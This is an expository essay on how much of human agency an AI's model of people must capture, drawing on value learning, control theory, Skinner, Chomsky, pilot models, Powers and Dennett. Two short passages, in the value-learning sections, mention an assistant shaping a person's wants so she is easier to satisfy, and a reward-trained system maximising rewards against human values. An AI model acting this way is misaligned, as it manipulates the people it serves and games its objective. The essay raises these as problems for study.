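# How Much of Human Agency a Model of People Must Capture to Build AI

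## What it means to model a person, and at what level

Anyone who builds an AI system to help people relies on a model of a person, meaning any rule, program or theory used to predict, explain or support what a person does. The model may be a written theory, a statistical pattern inside a neural network, or a line of code that nobody thought of as psychology. These models differ in how much they capture of a person's agency, which is roughly the capacity to act toward ends.

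An example from the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton shows why a builder should care how a system models people. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they describe a household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked. The robot has to learn what the household eats and when by watching, then check the cupboards and order what is missing. Suppose it does all this well, and on Monday someone in the house gives up crisps. If the robot models only past consumption, it will still buy crisps on Tuesday. It might hold off if its model can also represent resolutions, but its builder must have decided beforehand that people make resolutions.

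A model of people is hard to leave out. Chai and Railton cite the principle, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, that an effective and efficient regulator of a process needs a model of that process. This doesn't settle how rich the model must be, because Conant and Ashby count even a fixed mapping from the states of the process to the regulator's actions as a model.

### A post and a comment

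The question took its present form in March 2019, when Charlie Steiner, an independent writer on AI safety, posted an argument about value learning on the discussion site LessWrong. Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want and act on it. According to *Value Learning*, the site's reference entry, Daniel Dewey proposed the method in 2011. Dewey worried that a system trained to collect rewards would maximise them even where they differ from what people value. Instead of one fixed goal, Dewey would give the system several candidate utility functions, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. Each candidate would also have a probability, which changes as the system interacts with the world. The system then takes the action with the highest average score, weighting each candidate by its probability.

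For example, an assistant might be unsure whether a person cares mostly about comfort or mostly about thrift. On the comfort function, a room at 20 degrees scores 10 and a room at 18 scores 6. On the thrift function, the scores are 2 and 9. If the assistant assigns comfort a probability of 70 per cent, heating to 20 averages 7.6 and heating to 18 averages 6.9, so it heats to 20. After seeing her turn the radiator down a few times, it lowers that probability to 40 per cent. Heating to 20 now averages 5.2 and heating to 18 averages 7.8, so it heats to 18.

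All of this assumes that she wants one of the candidates, or some blend of them. Steiner denied that people are agents in the sense the method needs, because the wants an observer finds depend on the level of detail at which the observer describes the person. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata and was formerly a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replied in a comment that people who only responded to stimuli would not write a book about control theory. Taylor thought that a model of humans that could account for its own making would have to treat at least some humans as agents. Taylor later made a related point in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023), arguing that if humans have no values, they do not value getting AI to share their values, and the whole project needs restating.

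### Four kinds of model

For example, a woman is sitting in a room at 16 degrees but prefers 20. Four models of her, from simplest to richest, differ in how they describe what she does next.

A stimulus-response model maps each situation, with or without its history, to a response, and it represents no goal. For a person heating a room, the rule might be to turn the heater up enough to add 4 degrees when the room is at 16. Without a draught, the room reaches 20 and the model looks excellent. If a draught takes away 2 degrees, the room reaches only 18, and the model predicts that the person will leave the heater alone, because the rule doesn't include a target of 20.

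A feedback controller compares a sensed value with a set point and acts to shrink the difference. If a person heating a room to 20 degrees closes half the remaining gap at each step, a room that starts at 16 degrees goes to 18, 19 and then 19.5. If a draught then lowers the temperature by 2 degrees, to 17.5, the same rule brings it back up to 18.75 and then 19.375, even though the rule includes nothing about draughts.

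If a window stays open and lets out half a degree at every step, the room settles at 19 instead of 20, because at 19 the heater adds exactly the half degree that the window removes. Engineers fix this by making the controller respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one, which brings the room back to 20. But the window is still open, so the heater burns fuel all winter to replace the heat that escapes.

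With goal-directed agency, she would look for the draught. Goal-directed agency means choosing actions for their expected outcomes, and changing them when the expected outcome or its value changes. To do this, she needs a model of how the room works, including that cold air comes through gaps, windows shut and jumpers keep people warm. She compares her options and picks the one with the best expected result. If the window sticks, she tries blocking the gap with a rolled-up towel. She can also shut the window in the afternoon because she has heard a storm is coming, whereas the controller above does nothing until the thermometer drops.

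The two poorer models needed little more than a thermometer reading, but to describe her as looking for a draught, the modeller needs the concepts "draught" and "window" as she understands them. Steiner made this point in a follow-up post, *The AI is the model* (2019), using the phrase "abstraction is contagious". In Steiner's example, an AI that describes someone as wanting to go to the gym needs a concept of the person, and also concepts of "go" and "gym" that fit the person's own.

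A reflective agent can examine, endorse or revise her own goals, and can describe herself as having them. She may ask whether heating her home to 20 degrees is worth the fuel, settle on 18, and criticize herself a little for having wanted more. She may also become curious about why radiators overshoot and write a book about heating. A planner could write that book too if given a goal that the book would serve, but the planner model doesn't explain how wanting to be warm led her to want to understand heating.

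The ladder is a convenience that Chai and Railton would not accept as a general theory. They do put systems with a fixed set of responses, such as nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, at the bottom as the minimal form of agency. Above that, they think no single scale works, and they give each system its own profile across seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva swims toward light, dodges threats and picks a spot on the reef to settle, all without planning. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room, which is more than the controller above ever learns, but its manufacturer sets its purpose. Self-reflection belongs to a further group of capacities, along with memory for past episodes, theory of mind (the ability to model other minds) and self-regulation guided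 by norms.

People also have mixed profiles. The same woman snatches her hand from a hot radiator by reflex while deliberating about the gas bill. Chai and Railton point out that the wired-in behaviour of the lower rungs takes less thought and may serve an agent well in circumstances that keep recurring. The person modelling her can save effort in the same way. If she does the same thing every morning, a two-line rule is simpler than a theory of her mind and may predict her mornings just as well.

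### Why feedback is not stimulus-response

In the 2019 comment, Taylor went straight from models based on control theory to people acting on stimulus and response, as though the two were the same. The mistake is easy to make, because a thermostat taken off the wall and put on a bench is only a stimulus-response device. Its switch opens when the sensor is warmed and closes when the sensor is cooled.

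Once the thermostat is back on the wall, its switch drives the heater, which warms the air around the sensor. The experimenter can no longer choose the stimulus freely, because the device's output keeps changing it. If a reading lamp is placed under the thermostat, the sensor will soon show its usual 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold. A log of only sensor readings and heater output will show a nearly constant stimulus and a response that varies widely with the weather outside, which the sensor doesn't measure. An observer who looks for the stimulus behind each response will make little sense of that log, but can understand it by asking what the device is holding steady and against what disturbances.

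Psychologists cared about this difference long before people building AI did. William Powers, a control systems engineer who turned to psychology, wrote *Behavior* (1973) partly to argue against behaviourism, the school that explained conduct through stimuli, responses and past rewards. Powers thought the controller was a better model of a person, and he would have objected to classing it as a stimulus-response model.

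The set point also makes the controller easier to adjust. A table could list how much to heat the room at every temperature: at 16 add 2 degrees, at 18 add 1, at 19 add a half, and so on. While the target stays at 20, a system that follows this table will heat the room exactly as the controller does, and no one could tell the two apart from a record of the temperature. But if the occupant decides she would like 22, the builder has to change every row of the table, compared with one number in the controller. People change their targets all the time, so a builder who picks the table will have to rewrite it often.

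A controller therefore has something that can fairly be called a target, but it has no expectations about what its actions will bring about. This puts it between the other two. Taylor's sentence thus contains two claims, one about stimulus-response models and one about feedback models, and evidence that refutes the first may not refute the second.

### The theory in question

Control theory is the mathematical study of how to make a system follow a target by feeding measurements of its output back to its input, and of when such a loop will settle. The loop won't settle, for example, if the woman's controller adds two and a half times the gap at each step instead of half of it. The room's temperature then goes 16, 26, 11, 33.5, and each correction leaves it further from the target.

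Steam engineers met this problem first. Their engines had governors, pairs of spinning weights that rose as the engine sped up and so closed the steam valve. Some governors made the engine surge instead of holding it steady. In *On Governors* (1868), James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for how a small disturbance to the speed develops over time. He showed that the engine settles only if every component of the disturbance dies away, which engineers can check from the equations without building the machine.

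In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was trying to stop amplifiers from distorting telephone calls. He designed an amplifier with far more gain than it needed and subtracted a fraction of its output from its input. If the raw gain is A and the fraction is b, the overall gain is A / (1 + Ab). With a raw gain of 100,000 and a fraction of one hundredth, the overall gain is 99.9. If the raw gain falls by half, as it could with the valves of the time, the overall gain is still 99.8. Black gave up nearly all of the amplification, which looked perverse, to keep the gain steady.

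The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the idea to living things. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the flight of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, which meant treating the pilot as part of the system to be predicted. His 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. So feedback models of people are nearly as old as the general theory of feedback, and some of the same people made both. The work Maxwell, Black and Wiener did to create the theory is harder to describe as holding a sensed quantity at a set point, at least in any obvious way, so Taylor's choice of example has some force.

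### Sufficient for what

Which level of model is enough depends on what the model is for, and people in this debate use the word "model" in three ways without always saying which they mean.

A model may be sufficient to predict what a person will do, to some accuracy and over some range of situations. For example, a log showing that she sets the heating to 20°C at seven every weekday can predict most of her heating use in winter, even though it doesn't record any goal. Its predictions are likely to fail out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those it came from, such as when the fuel price doubles or she has a baby.

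A model must capture more to explain her. An explanation should let us work out what she would have done if things had been different. The only explanation in the log for her turning on the heating is that it was seven o'clock. The planner model includes a reason, from which we can infer that she would have left the heater alone if the room had already been warm.

A model can also be sufficient to serve her, meaning that an assistant can use it to choose actions that go well by her own standards. This can require much less than predicting her behavior. An ordinary thermostat serves her well without predicting anything about her, because she sets the temperature herself. But serving her can also require something that prediction doesn't provide. Suppose an assistant can forecast with certainty that she will turn the heating up when guests come and regret it when the bill arrives. The assistant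 can't determine from this forecast alone whether to turn up the heating for her.

Taylor's 2023 essay gives another case where helping a person takes more than copying what she wants. Alice wants good food in her own stomach. If Bob copies that want, he will feed himself. To help Alice, he has to translate her want into one of his own, which is to give her the food. Another difficulty, also raised in *Value Learning*, is that the helper can change what the person wants. An assistant that praises thrift every evening may persuade her to accept 18 degrees, after which she will be easy to satisfy.

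In *The AI is the model*, Steiner's minimum for value learning is an AI that can predict which actions will satisfy human values well, which falls under serving. The AI has to predict how good its own actions would be for the person, and her next move matters only so far as it bears on that. An engineer who shows that a feedback model reproduces someone's steering to within a few per cent has shown that the model is sufficient to predict steering. The objection from Taylor's book on control theory, that the model has no room for the person who wrote it, is a demand for explanation. The builder of the kitchen robot has to serve someone, and how much prediction and explanation that requires may differ between crisps and central heating.

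## The view that stimulus-response or feedback models are enough

Taylor assumed that a theory of people as responders to stimuli leaves out the people who write theories. B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who took such a theory further than anyone, would have disagreed. He spent more than twenty years on an account of speech that covered scientists' speech too, and in a 1955 lecture he attributed his own discoveries to conditioning. Control engineers got more precise quantitative results by making narrower claims, and their feedback models of pilots were good enough to help design aircraft. Powers, who also came from control engineering, tried to extend feedback models up to the level of a person's principles.

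### Behaviour selected by its consequences

A reflex starts with a stimulus, as when food touches a dog's tongue and the dog salivates. Ivan Pavlov showed that a signal that regularly comes before the food can also make the dog salivate. Skinner called such responses respondents. He wrote in *A Case History in Scientific Method* (1956) that he could not move from salivary reflexes to an animal's everyday business "without a jolt".

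He classed most of that everyday behavior as operants. An animal emits an operant without any stimulus that an observer can point to, and whether it repeats the behavior depends on what follows. When a rat in a box presses a bar and a food pellet drops, the rat starts pressing more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets come only while a light is on, the rat comes to press only then. The light marks an occasion on which pressing has produced food, but it doesn't force the press as food forces saliva. By rewarding closer and closer approximations to a new behavior, an experimenter can also get a rat or a pigeon to do things it would never have done by chance.

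This works rather like natural selection. Behaviour varies, and its consequences determine which variants persist. The model needs only a record of past food, not a representation of future food, to explain why the rat looks as though it is pressing in order to eat. It is still a stimulus-response model, but the response depends mostly on the history of consequences, and it covers far more of what people do than reflexes could.

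In the epilogue to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, an extended edition of his 1957 book, Skinner recalls a dinner at Harvard in 1934 where he sat next to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. They discussed behaviourism, and Whitehead ended with a friendly challenge to Skinner to account for his behaviour as he sat there saying, "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." The sentence was well chosen because there was no scorpion to act as a stimulus, and presumably nobody had ever rewarded Whitehead for saying it. Skinner drew up the outline of his book the next morning.

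The book treats speech as operant behaviour that other people reinforce, and it sorts utterances by their causes instead of their meanings. Meindl, Miller and Ivy illustrate the scheme in *Explaining Language* (2018) with a boy who says "bird". If he says it on seeing a bird, and his mother tells him he is right, it is what Skinner called a tact. If he says it because she asked what flies in the air, it is an intraverbal, since her words prompted it. A request is a mand, which arises from a present need and is reinforced when the speaker gets the thing requested. Speakers form new sentences from older pieces, each with its own history, when several influences bring those pieces out together.

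Skinner eventually guessed that Whitehead's black scorpion was a metaphor for behaviourism, the topic of the evening. He may have been right, but he made the guess after hearing the sentence, and it would not have helped him predict that Whitehead would mention a scorpion.

Skinner's account of his own research is more convincing, partly because he had a trunkful of old notes to work from. He had been recording the vibrations of an eight-foot runway as rats ran along it. He got tired of carrying each rat back to the start, so he built a return alley. The rats then paused before setting off again, and when he timed the delays he found that they changed in an orderly way, so he studied the delays instead. Later he made a food dispenser from a discarded wooden disc that happened to have a spindle. By winding string round the spindle he got a curve instead of a row of marks, and the curve's slope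 showed how fast the rat was responding. Then a dispenser jammed, and he got his first curve showing how responding dies away when no food comes.

He said he had never started from a hypothesis, but had tried things and done more of whatever produced order. "I have been telling you simply how I have been conditioned to behave," he told his audience. So a behaviourist did apply the model to the making of behaviourism, in print, six decades before Taylor's comment. Refuting him requires showing that his account of theorists fails, not just pointing out that theorists exist.

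Two episodes in the lecture are hard to explain on this view. One Saturday Skinner, whose eight rats each ate a hundred pellets a day, worked out that his supply would be gone by half past ten on Monday morning unless he spent the rest of the day making more. He asked himself why he had to reward every lever press, and decided to reward only one a minute. This led to his work on intermittent reinforcement, probably his most original. He tells the story as a joke about the deductive method, but he changed what he was doing because of a shortage he expected, which is what the planner model describes.

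In the other episode, Skinner had found that hungry rats press a lever faster, and he imagined a machine that gave a pellet after a fixed number of presses. A rat that grew hungrier would press faster, eat more and become less hungry, while a rat that grew less hungry would slow down. The experimenter could set a dial to keep a rat at any chosen level of hunger, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature. The idea didn't work, because rewarding rats by the number of presses produced a very different pattern of responding from rewarding them at timed intervals. Still, Skinner got the idea by reasoning about a feedback loop that nobody had built, so no result from that machine could have reinforced it.

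A behaviourist can reply that years of building apparatus had reinforced Skinner's habit of thinking in this way. They may have, but Skinner didn't trace that history, and he conceded that psychologists did not yet know enough about behaviour "to know how the scientist does what he does". His theory was meant to explain his own behaviour too, but he left the details to later work.

### What Chomsky objected to

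The linguist Noam Chomsky thought the details could never be supplied, because the theory's terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) starts with the term "stimulus". In the laboratory box, the stimulus is the light, and anyone can check whether it is on. But suppose someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner attributed the remark to subtle properties of the painting. The person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or brought back last summer's camping trip, and Skinner could have named a different property to explain each remark. An observer therefore learns what the stimulus was only by hearing the response, and can't use the stimulus to predict the response.

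Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever strengthens the behaviour it follows, so reinforcers strengthen behaviour by definition. This circularity does no harm in experiments that compare schedules of food pellets, because everyone can see the pellet. But Chomsky found that Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* also described writers as reinforced by readers centuries later, and children as reinforcing themselves by making aeroplane noises. In such cases the reinforcer didn't have to reach the person, or even exist. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants, likes or hopes for Y. If he is right, the theory can account for writers only by reintroducing goals and calling them reinforcement.

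Chomsky applied the same criticism to Skinner's account of science. Skinner had described confirming a scientific claim as increasing its strength, and he counted loudness and repetition among the signs of strength. Chomsky remarked that, taken literally, this would let us confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at crowds and ordering people to shout it. Skinner obviously meant something more like giving good reasons, but in that case "strength" is only a new word for justification.

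Chomsky also cited experiments. Rats that had explored a maze without reward made far fewer errors once food appeared than rats that hadn't explored it, and monkeys kept solving problems when the only reward was looking out of a window for thirty seconds. These results challenge Skinner less directly, because they count against the doctrine that learning requires reducing a drive such as hunger, and Chomsky acknowledged that Skinner rejected that doctrine. Later laboratory work on habits and goals is a better test.

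Skinner and Chomsky agreed that an outside observer can observe only what reached a person and what the person did, and must look for a function that links the two. They disagreed about how complicated that function is and how much of it comes from the person's internal structure. Chomsky therefore did not rule out the broadest kind of stimulus-response model, which is any mapping from a person's history to their next act. Language models, which learn to predict each piece of text from what came before, are mappings of this kind, though far richer than anything Skinner had in mind.

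In a 1967 preface Chomsky wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer his criticisms, but behaviourists soon did. In 1970 Kenneth MacCorquodale replied that Skinner was hypothesising that the known laws of operant behaviour extend to speech. He argued that a hypothesis isn't empty just because nobody has tested it yet. What someone says about a painting also depends on other things, such as who is listening and what they have just been talking about, and an observer could in principle record all of this beforehand. I think this answers the charge that the theory is empty, though it doesn't predict what the person will say.

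<br>

According to Meindl and colleagues, behaviour analysts have largely dismissed Chomsky's arguments, and Skinner's influence among them has kept growing. They use his categories to assess and teach children with autism who have difficulty with language. For example, a therapist can teach a child to ask for a drink by giving the child one when they ask. The therapist has already decided what the child should learn to say, so the method doesn't need a theory of where such decisions come from.

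Meindl and colleagues share Skinner's belief that people learn language as they learn other behaviour, but they doubt that his categories explain much. Skinner counted behaviour as verbal only if another person, trained to respond to it, provides the reinforcement. This definition is awkward for anyone who builds assistants, because under it a man who tells Siri to call his wife isn't engaging in verbal behaviour, though he would be if he gave a secretary the same instruction.

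Skinner might not have minded the complaint about explanation. *Burrhus F. Skinner* (Verplanck, 1954) opens with a passage that characterises his system as description rather than explanation. The system described rats pressing bars very well, but it described dinner conversation much less well.

### The pilot as a gain and a delay

Engineers asked the narrower question of how a pilot moves the stick. In 1930 two British researchers, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, wrote that the mathematics of piloted flight was almost impossible, because a pilot who follows one set of rules in one aircraft will change them in the next. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a report for NATO, McRuer and Krendel (1974) described how regular those changes turned out to be.

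In the basic experiment, the pilot watches a display that shows only the error and tries to keep it at zero. The error is the gap between a wandering target and whatever the stick controls. The experimenters vary what the stick does. When the stick sets a rate of movement, as it roughly does for the bank angle of many aircraft, an instructor pilot's stick movements look like a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When it sets an acceleration, as in a spacecraft with its damping switched off, the same pilot responds to how fast the error is changing, with a delay of 0.43 seconds. When it sets the position directly, a less practised subject's movements follow the accumulated error, with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

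These are three different rules, but each makes up for what the machine lacks, and pilot and machine together behave in nearly the same way every time. The output moves at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier. Duane McRuer's crossover model expresses this regularity. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, describes it as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. In symbols:

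Yp·Yc ≈ ωc·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

Yp stands for the pilot's response and Yc for the aircraft's. ω is the frequency at which the error oscillates, in radians per second, and τ is the delay. j is the square root of minus one, which engineers use to keep track of timing. The gain ωc is also the crossover frequency, which gives the model its name. When the error oscillates more slowly than ωc, the loop's response is larger than the error and the aircraft follows the target closely. Above ωc, the response is smaller than the error and has little effect.

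At the crossover frequency itself the two are equal in size, and everything depends on timing. A correction that lags by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, pushes the wrong way and keeps the wobble going. The integration always costs 90 degrees of lag, and the delay costs a further ωc·τ. What remains is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − ωc·τ

With ωc at 4 radians per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds reduces the phase margin by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, and leaves a comfortable margin of about 44 degrees. If a sluggish display raises the delay to 0.35 seconds, the reduction grows to 1.4 radians, or about 80 degrees. The margin is then only about 10 degrees, so the aircraft will rock back and forth after each correction.

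The pilot can restore the 44-degree margin despite the longer delay by correcting more gently, which means lowering ωc from 4 to about 2.3, but the error then grows. McRuer and Krendel give a rough rule that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the target's mean squared movement, is a third of (ωi/ωc)², where ωi is the highest frequency in the target's movement. If ωi is 1 radian per second, the typical error rises from about 14 per cent of the target's movement to about 25 per cent. A designer can calculate this by hand before anyone builds the display.

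Measurements on trained subjects gave values in this range. For rate control, McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which by the simple formula leaves a margin of about 41 degrees. For acceleration control, they report 3.25 and 0.33 seconds, which leaves about 29 degrees. Engineers have used pilot models of this family to diagnose oscillations caused by pilots' own corrections, improve carrier landings and compare cockpit displays. The software company MathWorks offers the crossover model as a ready-made simulation block.

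The equation has no term for a belief or a plan. It is the best evidence for the view that feedback is enough, because it gives numerical predictions about people in a job where mistakes can be fatal.

The crossover model does rely on purpose in one respect, though. Crowley and Skan were right that no fixed rule describes the pilot, so the model assumes that the pilot will find whatever rule keeps the loop stable and the error small in the aircraft at hand. The analyst then works out which rule that is. The equation therefore describes the result of the pilot's adaptation but contains no mechanism for adapting. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* points out that pilots also trade accuracy against mental effort, and a designer can't predict from the equation alone what balance they will choose.

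The model also applies only when the target seems to move at random, the aircraft's behaviour stays constant, and there are at least five to ten seconds of data to average over. MathWorks warns that its block is valid only near the crossover frequency and not for sudden steps. McRuer and Krendel found that when the target jumps, skilled pilots push the stick hard one way and then hard the other, close to the fastest manoeuvre possible, before going back to tracking the error. If the aircraft's response suddenly changes from position control to acceleration control, pilots notice within about a second but may oscillate for six to twenty seconds while they find a new rule.

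With practice, pilots depart further from the error-correction model. If they can see the target as well as the error, they begin to respond to the target directly. If the target's movement repeats, they learn the pattern and can make the right movements almost without looking at the error. McRuer and Krendel call this "precognitive" control and compare it to a driver's practised manoeuvre for overtaking a car. They place it at the top of their scale of skill and error-correction at the bottom, though they say a pilot should keep glancing at the error in case of surprises.

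Someone other than the pilot decides what counts as an error. The designer chooses what the display shows, and the mission determines where the aircraft should go. The equation does not cover a pilot who looks at the weather and diverts to another airport. This would not have surprised McRuer and Krendel, who describe the pilot as a knowledgeable part of the system whose judgement sets the standard for its performance.

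### Controllers that set other controllers' targets

One controller can set another's target. Powers built his theory of people, now called perceptual control theory, on this idea. In *Behavior*, he arranged controllers in a hierarchy in which the higher ones act only by changing the set points of the ones below, not by moving muscles directly.

The lowest controllers hold the tension in single muscles. When someone flexes a wrist, a wrist controller sets new targets for many muscle controllers, and each of these corrects for its own disturbances, so the person doesn't compute a command for each muscle. Powers put controllers above these for the posture of a whole hand, for smooth changes such as a rising note, and for sequences such as walking somewhere. The woman in the cold room fits the scheme well. A controller for her comfort raises the thermostat's target, and one for her household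 budget may lower her comfort target.

The hierarchy explains why people can reach the same end by different movements without planning each one. It also offers an account of indecision. When two controllers act on the same quantity with different targets, each pushes as hard as it can while the quantity is between those targets, so the pushes cancel and the quantity drifts. Powers's example in *Behavior* is a man who wants to be nice but also wants to be strong and self-sufficient. Between the two targets, he neither warms up nor defends himself. If someone coaxes him, he starts to warm up, then feels manipulated and turns cutting. If someone treats him unfairly, he starts to defend himself, then softens this with an apologetic giggle.

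Powers discussed an experiment on cats to show what stimulus-response psychology misses by ignoring the target. When researchers stimulated certain neurons, the cat sometimes moved one way and sometimes the other. This makes sense if the stimulation set a target position, because the direction would then depend on where the cat started.

His followers turned the idea into a method, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The tester disturbs something that a person might be controlling. If it hardly changes, and nothing else is holding it in place, the person is probably keeping it steady. A builder could use the test to find some of a user's targets without asking.

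Powers's top four levels control relationships, programs (step-by-step procedures), principles and system concepts. A theory of control would have to come from these levels, but they are the least supported. According to a 2015 LessWrong summary of *Behavior*, he fitted all four into one chapter, with very little of the kind of evidence he gave for the lower levels. Still, it's possible to sketch how they might produce a theory. Suppose Maxwell has a high-level target of understanding why governors behave as they do. He perceives that his understanding falls short, and this error sets lower-level targets, such as getting hold of a governor, writing out its equations and checking them.

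When a room is too cold, the sign of the error shows which way to turn the heater, but when Maxwell lacks a theory, the error doesn't show which equation to write next. Powers did propose a process for such cases, which he called reorganization. When errors that matter to the organism persist, the control system changes its own connections more or less at random until the errors shrink.

Random change can find a better grip on a tennis racket, but it is less likely to find the right equation. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10^20 strings of twenty, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A defender can answer that nobody starts from nothing, and that reorganization keeps each small improvement, much as Skinner's pigeons learned elaborate performances in stages. But keeping small improvements helps only if a half-right theory reduces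 the error more than a wrong one does, and often it doesn't.

It would help to judge whether an equation is likely to work before trying it. Powers's program level could in principle do this, since a program can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out. But a system that considers possible equations, works out what each would predict, and pursues the most promising one is choosing its actions by their expected results. Feedback loops would then be a proposal about what goal-directed agency is made of, not a replacement for it.

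## The view that the model must account for the people who made it

Skinner and Powers started from simple mechanisms and tried to work up to the people who write theories. In a 2019 comment, Taylor instead starts with someone who is making a model of people and asks what that model has to contain. The comment is a few sentences long, and Taylor later asked readers to treat it as speculative idea generation, not a settled opinion. It contains three arguments, which rest on different premises and can fail separately.

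### Three arguments in one comment

The argument from practice is about the builder's own position:

1. Someone is deciding whether to build an AI, or what kind to build.
2. A person who wanted nothing would have no reason to build an AI, and no reason to refrain.
3. So the builder wants something from the AI.
4. Anyone who wants a thing is an agent with respect to that thing.
5. So the builder is an agent with respect to what the AI is for.

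The argument from generativity is about the builder's model. It relies on what we can call the generativity requirement, the demand that a model of humans be able to produce what humans have produced, including the model itself:

1. People who only responded to stimuli, or only corrected errors as a thermostat does, would not write a book about control theory.
2. Some people did write such books, and the builder's model of people is a work of the same kind.
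3. So a model of people that can generate itself must include people who do more than respond and correct.
4. People who make a model for a purpose are acting as agents.
5. So a self-generating model assigns agency to at least some humans, enough to reflect the builder's goals in making it.

The argument from context is about how much agency is enough:

1. The builder is modelling people in order to get an AI that does what the builder wants.
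2. A model is good enough for a purpose if it lets the builder achieve that purpose.
3. A self-generating model assigns enough agency to reflect the builder's goals.
4. So that much agency is enough here, whatever people may be like in some deeper sense.

Taylor defended the argument from practice with a short dialogue. One speaker says that humans don't want things, so it would be bad to make an AI that assumes they do. The other asks what "bad" means, and the first ends up defining it by what the people involved want. Steiner rewrote the first speaker's part so that the speaker agrees that people want things in the everyday sense, because talk of wanting is useful for predicting them. The speaker denies only that a person's physical state determines one privileged answer to what they want.

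Taylor largely accepted this, so both agreed that the builder wants something. In step 4, though, "agent" now means only that it is useful to describe the builder as wanting something. That is enough to give the project a purpose, but not to settle what to put in the AI's model.

The arguments also cover fewer people than they seem to. They support treating the builder as an agent, along with "at least some humans" in the builder's model. The woman in the cold room has never modelled anybody, so they apply to her only if the builder's goal is to give her what she wants. She does have the same kind of brain as the builder, and it would be odd if only people who theorise about people had goals. This is a good reason to treat her as an agent, but it comes from biology and doesn't depend on whether a model can generate itself.

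### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an older form of the argument in *True Believers* (1981). He described three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system consists of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes the system will do what its maker designed it to do. Most people use the design stance to predict what their alarm clocks will do, without knowing whether there are springs or chips inside.

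Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. They then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in many situations.

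He used a lectern to show why the method is justified only when it improves our predictions. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it won't move. But everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it added nothing to the prediction.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, had raised an objection. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the Dow Jones's closing figure days ahead by tracking particles, without thinking of anyone as buying or selling. From their point of view, people would not have beliefs, which suggests that beliefs exist only for observers who can't do the physics.

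Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. When a broker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But they don't see that the order would have had the same effect on the market if he had moved his fingers differently or if someone else had placed it.

He then imagined a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a crash. The Earthling's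 success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

Dennett pointed out a flaw in his own story, which is that a Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He suggested fixing this by disguising the Earthling as another Martian, but decided that the flaw was more instructive than the fix. He concluded that beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate view themselves as intentional systems, so the Martians must have the idea even if they fail to apply it to humans. Taylor's argument from generativity is similar, since in both arguments the maker of the model has agency even when the model leaves it out.

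A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also use physics to predict the Earthling, down to the exact words of the Earthling's forecast. Dennett accepted this in a note, but added that the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter so cut off from the relevant facts had produced a true sentence. The Martian can therefore predict everything without being able to explain the Earthling.

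Dennett also limited his conclusion. He held that theorists can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves, but need to take it toward others only for certain purposes, such as learning what those others know. A Martian that didn't want to learn from people could go on treating them as particles. An assistant that has to find out from the woman how warm she likes her room would need to take the intentional stance toward her.

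### The norms behind a factual claim

Taylor argued in a later essay that every claim about what is the case relies on some claim about what ought to be. On this view, theorists cannot escape the argument from practice by building nothing and merely stating as fact that people are complicated thermostats, because that statement also commits them to a claim about what ought to be.

Taylor's simplest example is the belief that there is a plate on the desk. Someone who asks themselves why they believe this will eventually appeal to their eyesight working properly, that is, as eyesight ought to work. Similarly, people have little reason to believe what mathematicians report about Fermat's last theorem unless mathematicians check proofs as they ought to. People who trust their own reasoning also rely on themselves to reason as they should.

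In reply to critics, Taylor put part of this in terms of probability. Let R be a person's inner report that X is true, and suppose the report would come whether or not X was true. If the person starts out 50 per cent confident in X, Bayes' rule gives:

P(X | R) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The report should leave the person exactly as unsure as before. Anyone who becomes certain of X because of the report must therefore think the report depends on whether X is true, or else hold inconsistent beliefs.

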